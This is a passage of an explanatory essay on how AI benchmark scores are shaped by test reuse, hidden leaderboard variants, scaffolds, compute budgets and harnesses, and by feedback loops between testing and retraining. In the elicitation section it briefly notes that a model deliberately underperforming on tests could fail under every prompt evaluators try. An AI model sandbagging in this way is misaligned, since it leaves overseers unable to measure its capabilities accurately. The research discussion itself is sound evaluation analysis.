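| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When models were allowed five guesses per image on ImageNet, the best model lost about as much accuracy as the field had gained in five years. But the order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the original ImageNet test came third on the new images, the fourth-best came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

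Recht and colleagues divide the change in a model's error rate *L* into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here *S* is the original test, *D* is the population of images it came from, and *S′* and *D′* are their new counterparts. The first part is the adaptivity gap, which is caused by reusing the original test. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images are harder. The third is sampling error, which is at most about one point with 10,000 images, far too small to explain the drops.

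To separate the first two parts, the researchers compared earlier and later models. Later models lost less accuracy, although they come from more rounds of tuning on the same test and should have lost more if reuse had caused the drops. Accuracy on the new tests was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original ones. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The researchers concluded that the new images were harder for the models, and that adaptive reuse probably had little to do with the drops.

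That argument depends partly on measuring progress in percentage points. Scores near 100% are squeezed together, and a harder test spreads them out. For the two CIFAR-10 models in the table, the better model's lead seems to grow on the new test when measured in points but shrink when measured by the ratio of errors. The gap went from 12.8 points on the original test to 22.4 on the new one, while the better model went from making a ninth as many errors as the older one to a sixth as many. The models' unchanged order is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale.

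The researchers also showed that the scores are sensitive to the choice of images. They had paid workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given class, and built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool. On the photographs that the most workers had picked, models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original test. On photographs matched to the original test by how often workers picked them, models scored 11.8 points lower. This supports the distribution gap as an explanation, but it is unclear why the matched photographs were harder, since workers had picked them slightly more often than the original ones.

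The study also can't rule out that reuse raised every model's original score by about the same amount. The ranking would then be unchanged, but all the original scores would be too high.

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner comparison because nobody has to recreate an old test years later. During a contest, participants see their scores on one part of the test data. Kaggle uses a second part only once, to determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of results in 120 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though participants had submitted repeatedly.

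### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt had already suggested one explanation. Researchers who use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

Another explanation is that the models were too similar for developers to overfit the test by choosing among them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* proves much tighter limits on the error from reusing a test when models make many of the same mistakes, because a thousand near-copies give a developer little more to choose from than a few models would. Recht and colleagues similarly note that researchers trained the image classifiers by similar methods on the same fixed set of images, so they could reach only a small share of all possible models.

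Having more classes also reduces overfitting to a reused test set. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that an attacker guessing among many classes learns less from each score. The bias from their best practical attack is roughly inversely proportional to the number of classes. This would protect ImageNet much more than CIFAR-10, yet CIFAR-10 showed no more sign of overfitting, so the number of classes can't be the main explanation for both results.

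Reuse does cause harm in some cases. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines how often an automatic search for good training settings ends with a setting that is actually worse than one it had selected earlier. This happened in about 40% of searches. The problem was much smaller when the search averaged its scores over many different splits of the data than when it relied on a single holdout.

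*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper on systems that generate text and images, reviews the ImageNet and Kaggle studies and concludes, to its authors' surprise, that overfitting was not the main issue. This is somewhat reassuring for language models, but two of the conditions that protected the older benchmarks from overfitting are weaker for language models.

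Language-model developers each choose their own training data, often with the benchmarks in mind, so some models can be better prepared for a test than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that unequal training on the test task can reorder a ranking. A study of adaptive reuse among image classifiers trained on the same data would not be expected to show this effect.

Many language-model tests are also small. ImageNet's original test had 50,000 images, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, so chance errors are about ten times as large on SWE-bench Verified for a model with the same accuracy on both. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of many checkpoints, chance therefore inflates the chosen checkpoint's score more on the smaller test.

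### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking that lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points means that voters would prefer the leading model about 64% of the time. The prompts keep changing, which should make it harder to tune a model to the ranking than to a fixed test.

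In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they chose to release. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. The conference version adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops competing models, and they disclose this.

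To see how much luck was involved, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, the company that runs the ranking, objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores don't differ significantly. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Because scores vary by chance, discarding the lower one biases the result in the developer's favor, whether or not the difference is significant.

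The two sides disagree more about the size of the bias. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replies that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed, and calculates a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Cohere's identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points. More votes reduce the gain, so LMArena's lower figure is plausible for variants with thousands of votes each. Much larger gains would require variants that really differ in how much voters like them, so part of the gain would be real.

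LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. The new votes are a fresh test, and they reduce the bias to the extent that they outweigh the early votes. If the early votes stay in the total, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 early ones halves the bias. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

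The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first reply, which stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. He thought this missed the main problem, which is that developers have an incentive to game the ranking if they can submit dozens of models and hide all but the best. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Picking the best of three equally good variants raises the score by less than one standard error, compared with two for the best of 27.

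Private testing also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every prompt sent to it, and testing more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights received 29.7% between them. LMArena replies that open models account for 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and including them brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

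The data could help because prompts recur. In the sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a small model three times, varying the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They then recorded how often each version beat Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts that uses a language model as the judge.

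| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But a model could become much better at answering people's requests without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a great deal with Arena-like prompts and doesn't improve MMLU accuracy, but it doesn't show how much the data would help with other conversations.

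LMArena objects that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the result is not evidence about the Arena itself. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. That correlation makes a gain on the Arena likely, but it might weaken among models that developers trained on Arena data, for the reason Goodhart gave.

Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck in the early ones, but the new votes come from the same kind of voter. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented among Arena users, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. If a company chose a variant because it pleased these users, the variant could keep its rank however many new votes were collected and still do badly with students of medieval literature.

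## How prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets change the measured capability

A developer who has settled on a model can still raise its score through elicitation, which is the search for prompts, tools and settings (including the amount of computation per task) under which a model shows what it can do. On Harding and Sharadin's account, one favourable set of conditions is enough for a capability, so the evaluator is looking for the best conditions and has time to try only some of them. If A(c) is the share of tasks the model solves under conditions c, then

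$$\max_{c\,\in\,\text{tried}} A(c) \;\le\; \max_{c\,\in\,\text{possible}} A(c)$$

A score is usually a lower bound on a model's capability, and a failure is evidence that the model lacks the capability only to the extent that the evaluator searched thoroughly for a prompt that works. If 5% of the prompts an evaluator might write would work, there is a 36% chance that twenty prompts picked at random would all fail, and a 5% chance that sixty would. In practice, evaluators don't know what share of prompts would work, and a model that deliberately underperforms on tests could fail under every prompt they try.

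The inequality applies to true success rates, but the evaluator has only scores. If someone tries 27 prompts on the same 500 questions and reports the best result, luck inflates that result, just as it inflates the best score among 27 models. The reported result can be higher than the model would score on new questions under any conditions, and then it is not a lower bound on the model's capability.

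### How much scaffolds and budgets matter

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same 139 questions from GAIA. This benchmark tests general assistants on tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, it takes three roles, planning the work, carrying out each step and reviewing the result. In the third, it writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The design gave each combination of model and scaffold three attempts per question.

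On the harder of two levels, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of three Anthropic models in the study. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, had a gap of 14 points, which grew to 28 when Starace excluded the many runs that a software fault had spoiled in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Opus did not fit that prediction at the harder level, though its gap at the easier level was only 3 points after the same correction.

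The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so some of Opus's 28 points may come from the tools. The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone would produce a gap of a few points, and it may account for most of GPT-5.5's 6 points. Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model to save money, and a model that plans well by itself might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

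A larger scaffold does not necessarily produce a higher score. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, about 100 lines long, has reported results on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as systems about a thousand times larger, although these figures come from the agents' developers and were obtained with different models.

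Changing the scaffold may affect rankings less than scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which scaffold changes made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. That stability is less reassuring if evaluators put more work into some models than others. METR, for example, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon research and did less for the rest. It treats the results as reasonable lower bounds, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on the difference between the models. If one model can solve at least 60% of a set of tasks and another at least 50%, the second may still be better.

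The computing budget also affects measured capability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. They allowed 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where published evaluations typically allow about 64,000. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they allowed 10 million, where 1 million is typical.

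When the history of an attempt grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model had written, a technique called compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the experiment, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the other it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. The researchers also used results from two earlier cybersecurity tests run in much the same way.

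Scores kept rising well past the usual computing budgets on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, the cybersecurity tests and TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide progress. For example, if an old model levels off at 40% and a new one reaches 70% with 10 million tokens, a test that stops both at 100,000 tokens might give them almost the same score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score.

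They regard their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. This needs qualifying for the runs with feedback, because a model that learns whether each answer is right can keep guessing until one is. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets similar feedback, because the attack either works or doesn't. But a doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis usually can't tell the model at once whether it was right. Success with feedback shows that a model can find the right answer when its guesses are checked, which is easier than giving the right answer without a check.

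Published claims that AI fails at something often rest on much less searching for ways to make it succeed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared the model each paper tested (the strongest, if there were several) with the best one available to the public at the time. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Starace cites the audit but gives a median of 10.85 points and 4,766 papers, the number whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse.

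Most papers don't report test dates, so the researchers had to estimate many of them. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This smaller gap may not hold for the other papers, since researchers who record the date may also take more care to test a recent model.

The index captures only the choice of model, but the audit also checked whether papers recorded their settings. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. They did not repeat any of the tests, so they can't tell how many reported failures a better model or better settings would reverse. But a test of one older model under unrecorded settings is weak evidence that AI cannot do something, because that claim requires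 trying different models as well as different prompts.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

On the day in September 2026 when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit organisation ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is

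$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra failed more than a third of the games.

Both scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels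 of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The 99.9% is the best of six scores, but the other five lie between 96.7% and 98.6%, so picking the best adds little. The benefit of more reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the adapter.

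OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect, found two months earlier with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions that differed from its training.

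ARC Prize was cautious about harnesses because of tests it ran before launching the benchmark. It hired researchers to study three of the games and write harnesses, then tried these on games the researchers had not seen. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the score stayed at 0%. The first result shows that the original 0% was not the model's limit, and the second shows that a harness built around a few games may not help on others. In July, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejected harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Two months later, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result.

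It treats the Standard score, 62.7%, as the "apples-to-apples" figure for comparing companies. OpenAI cited 99.9% in its announcement and said Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it was among those that compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still an eightfold increase. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't replace the missing adapter score because it comes from the public games.

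A shared harness may still handicap some models more than others. If OpenAI's models lose more than their rivals when the software discards their reasoning, the Standard harness ranks them too low. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under its own best conditions, but here the best scores may all be close to 100%. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The Standard harness still distinguishes between models that would score about the same under their best conditions.

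Astra's two scores measure either one system or two, depending on what counts as part of the system. If the model is the calculation that its weights define, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, both scores belong to one model and the higher is better evidence of what it can do. The adapter gives Astra a better memory but no knowledge of the games, so it doesn't do the task for the model. Barbaste and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, which makes Astra two agents with one score each. TNW similarly describes what scored 99.9% as an assembled system and what OpenAI sells as a model. But any developer can switch on the same features, as TNW also notes, so customers can assemble the system too.

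ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. For a comparison with people, though, the adapter seems closer to the human test, since human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run programs. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people it tested had no such tools.

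### Prompts that later models no longer need

A developer who finds that a prompt or scaffold raises scores has a reason to build its effect into the next model. The best-known example is step-by-step reasoning. Khan (2025) recounts in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* that researchers first found that models were much better at arithmetic and logic when they wrote out intermediate steps. Others then found that adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt was enough. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers first applied the technique to GPT-3 from outside the model, then OpenAI developed its own version internally and released it in 2024 as o1, a model that reasons before answering without being told to.

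In a simple form of this loop, the developer runs a model with the helpful prompt, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and deletes the prompt from the record. The developer then trains the next model to produce the same reasoning from the question alone.

This complicates comparisons between model generations. Suppose an old model scores 50% on bare questions and 70% with the helpful prompt, while its successor scores 72% either way. People who never knew the prompt benefit from the full 22-point gain on bare questions, but what the models can do under good conditions has grown by only 2 points. Reporting only the 22-point gain overstates this growth, because the old model could already gain 20 of those points with the prompt.

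Using the old prompt for both models can cause the opposite error. Khan tested three prompts on GSM8K: the first gave only the question, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added strict rules, such as using only the numbers in the problem and no common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88%, 93% and 97%. On 1,317 problems, a model listed as GPT-5 scored 96.4% with the second prompt but 94.0% with the third. The newer model therefore looks better than GPT-4o with the second prompt and worse with the third.

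The rules helped GPT-4o, for example, on a problem in which a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. With the step-by-step prompt, the model reduced the number of guests by a quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75. With the rules, it followed the wording of the problem. Khan's explanation for the newer model's result is that it already made few such mistakes, and the rules made it read problems too literally.

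The evidence for the newer model's loss is stronger than the evidence for GPT-4o's gain. GPT-4o's four-point gain comes from four problems, and if the two prompts were equally good, all four would favour the same one about one time in eight. The newer model's loss is 31 problems, which is hard to attribute to chance. But Khan ran each problem only once, on a single benchmark. Khan also lists the newer model as a preview dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model the result describes.

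### Eliciting a capability and teaching it

A gain from fine-tuning is harder to classify than one from a better prompt, because the training may get a model to use a skill it already has or may teach it a new one. The same problem arises when models are given equal preparation before testing. One way to distinguish these cases is by where the information needed for success came from. Training elicits a capability to the extent that the information was already in the weights, and teaches it to the extent that the training supplied the information.

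The amount of training needed gives a first indication of whether it elicited an ability or taught it, as Harding and Sharadin suggest. Suppose one model goes from 10% to 60% on a mathematics test after fifty examples and gains almost nothing from the next five thousand. Fifty examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so most of the gain was probably elicitation. If another model is at 14% after fifty examples and needs all five thousand to reach 60%, teaching is more likely. But a few examples are enough to teach something small. For instance, a model might learn the whole key to a new cipher from ten sentences with translations.

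Another test is whether the gain extends to tasks the model didn't practise. An evaluator could fine-tune a model on algebra problems and then test it on geometry. If its geometry improves as much as its algebra, the algebra examples can't have taught it the geometry. A gain limited to the practised task suggests that the examples taught the skill. Similarly, the official ranking in *ARC-AGI-3* aims to discount systems specially prepared for the games, because such preparation can raise the score without improving performance in any other domain. But a gain that spreads could still come from teaching, since some newly taught habits, such as checking one's work, would help with nearly everything.

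A control run could help with both problems. The evaluator would train a second copy of the model on the same questions, but with wrong solutions laid out in the same way. If the second copy improves about as much as the first, the model learned the layout, or learned to attempt the questions, and could already do the mathematics.

Some cases would still be hard to classify as elicitation or teaching. Reinforcement learning can improve a model without showing it any solutions, because the model writes the attempts and the training program only grades them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten. It will produce a full solution about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem 35% of the time. The original model sometimes got each step right, which suggests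 elicitation, but it had almost no chance of producing the full solution. If availability is a matter of degree, as Harding and Sharadin's amendment implies, there may be no exact point at which elicitation became teaching.

A model that learns quickly poses a different problem, because a newly learned capability can look like an elicited one. A model that knows twenty programming languages might learn an unfamiliar one from thirty examples and then write all sorts of programs in it. This looks like elicitation by both tests, since the examples were few and the gain was broad. But before those examples, the model had only general programming skill and the ability to learn languages quickly. It could not write in the new language because it had not been trained on its vocabulary.

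For some decisions, it hardly matters whether training elicits a capability or teaches it. A government that wants to know whether criminals could misuse a model with public weights needs to know how much data, money and expertise it would take to make the model useful to them.

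## Fixed points of a loop between testing and training

Developers retrain and retest their models many times, and the scores may eventually reach a fixed point, where another round doesn't change them. A stable score may not be more accurate than one that is still changing, though it can look more trustworthy. The closest existing theory concerns forecasts that change the events they predict.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

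In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people act on a published forecast and so change the economy it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this influence performativity and point out that it can make a prediction either more or less likely to come true. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

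Two papers from 1954 used mathematics to answer whether a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and still be right. The social scientist Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with prices.

Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of victory makes some supporters stay at home, so each point forecast above 50% lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point. If the forecaster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 53.75% and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 54%, the candidate loses one point and gets exactly 54%.

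A correct forecast exists in far more complicated cases too. Draw a square with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the forecast equals the result. Now draw a curve showing the result that would follow each possible forecast. It starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point comes true. In symbols, if *P* is the forecast and *R*(*P*) the result that follows it, some forecast satisfies

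$$P = R(P)$$

For a single quantity, this is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are the ones a forecaster would face even if nobody heard the forecast.

Simon's proof bore on a dispute about whether the social sciences can resemble physics. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a 1982 article offered as a refutation of Simon, describes critics who thought the social sciences could not, partly because a prediction about society can make itself false. One weakness of the proof is that it uses continuous quantities, while votes come in whole numbers, and a curve made of separate points can cross the diagonal without touching it. This matters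 little in a large electorate, because if changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than a few votes, some forecast will be right to within a few votes.

A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't show how to find the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster would have to know the whole response curve, including how much people believe the forecast. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 model of farm prices, in which prices settle if the published forecast is perfect but never reach equilibrium if it is not. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that when the economy is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

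The curve can also cross the diagonal more than once. If everyone believes a forecast that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money and it fails, but if everyone believes it will survive, they leave their money there and it survives. Either forecast would be correct, so a correct forecast doesn't show that the outcome would have been the same whatever the forecaster said.

Some of these difficulties have a mathematical solution. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can efficiently find forecasts that match the results on average, even if the response curve has jumps. The forecaster publishes forecasts, observes the results and corrects systematic errors. The method may have to choose at random between several forecasts.

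But Perdomo also proves that forecasts can match the results perfectly and be almost useless. As an extreme example, suppose a bank's terms cause borrowers to repay with exactly the probability the bank forecasts. If the bank gives everyone a 50% chance, half of them repay. Its forecasts are right on average, but they don't distinguish the borrowers who repay from those who don't. If it had given everyone a 100% chance, everyone would have repaid and every forecast would have been exactly right.

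### Models that shape their own data

Machine-learning systems make many such forecasts at once, and developers regularly retrain them on the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a theory of this process in *Performative Prediction* (2021). For example, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on records that the previous model's predictions influenced.

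Let θ stand for a model's parameters, *D*(θ) for the data that result from using that model, and ℓ for its loss on one example *Z*. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of good model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that result from its own use. If the bank retrains on those data, it gets the same model back, so a stable model is a fixed point of retraining. A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when the bank judges each candidate on the data that would result from using that candidate.

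Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their example also works for loans. Suppose 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would repay if forecasts had no influence. For each percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50%, the repayment rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable model predicts 63.3% and 36.7%, and the groups repay at those rates. The model with the lowest average squared error predicts 70% and 30%, but the groups then repay at rates of 65% and 35%. Its exaggerated forecasts push the groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each borrower easier to predict.

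Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a model's error in this setting. The model can predict the existing data better, which they call learning, or change the data to make them easier to predict, which they call steering. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give its owner a reason to replace it, even if another model would do better.

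Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change, *L* limits how much a change in the data alters the correction that training makes, and γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εL/γ. If that factor is 0.5, five rounds remove about 97% of the distance. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. When ε is small compared with γ, every stable model is close to every optimal one, provided that the loss doesn't change too steeply with the data. The loss of a large neural network doesn't curve upwards everywhere in this way, so the theorem doesn't directly cover language models.

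### Responses with a jump

The theorem also does not apply when a small change in a prediction has a large effect. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Pupils just below the cutoff graduate much more often than pupils just above it.

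Perdomo and colleagues use an extreme case to show that there may then be no stable model. In their example, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below 50% and certain not to happen otherwise. If the model forecasts 0%, the event happens, so retraining raises the forecast to 100%. Now the event doesn't happen, so retraining lowers the forecast to 0%, and the cycle repeats forever.

A developer's rule for choosing training data could have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains each new model from scratch and adds mathematics exercises whenever the previous model scored below 80. Models trained with the exercises score 85, and those trained without them score 75. The scores will alternate between 75 and 85 and never settle, even if the test measures each model accurately.

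Even when a single stable model exists, finding it can take an impractical amount of computation. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. In the event example, a forecaster who chose at random between 49% and 51% would be close to stable, because the event would happen half the time and the best single forecast for those results, 50%, would have only a slightly lower loss.

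Farina and Perdomo show how to find such mixtures with a no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Their proof doesn't require the data to respond smoothly, so it also covers decisions based on thresholds. These are common in medicine, where doctors may treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves more directly that stable mixtures exist, using the minimax theorem from game theory. But a developer who used a stable mixture would keep switching between models whose scores could differ, so there would be no single system with a settled score.

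### What strong feedback preserves

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers what retraining finds when a model has a strong influence on its data. He assumes that the average outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model and a part that does:

$$\text{average outcome} = \alpha f^* + \beta h$$

The prediction in use is *h*, and *f*\* is the stable signal, which the prediction doesn't affect. α and β are the strengths of their influences on the outcome. In Hardt's main example, the outcome is how long people watch a video, and the stable signal could be the video's quality. The prediction also affects watch time, because the site displays videos more prominently when their predicted watch time is longer.

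If the developer retrains the model to minimise squared error, the best new prediction is the average outcome that followed the old one. The prediction in round *t* + 1 is therefore

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$$

At a fixed point, the old and new predictions are the same number *f*, so *f* = α*f*\* + β*f*. Moving β*f* to the left-hand side and dividing by 1 − β gives

$$f = \frac{\alpha f^*}{1-\beta}$$

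Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β. Retraining therefore converges to this point from any starting prediction if β is between −1 and 1.

For example, let the stable signal be 40 and α be 0.5, so that quality contributes 20 to the outcome in every round. Starting from a prediction of 0, the results depend on β as follows:

| Round | Prediction, β = 0.5 | Prediction, β = 0.8 | Prediction, β = 1.2 |
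|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
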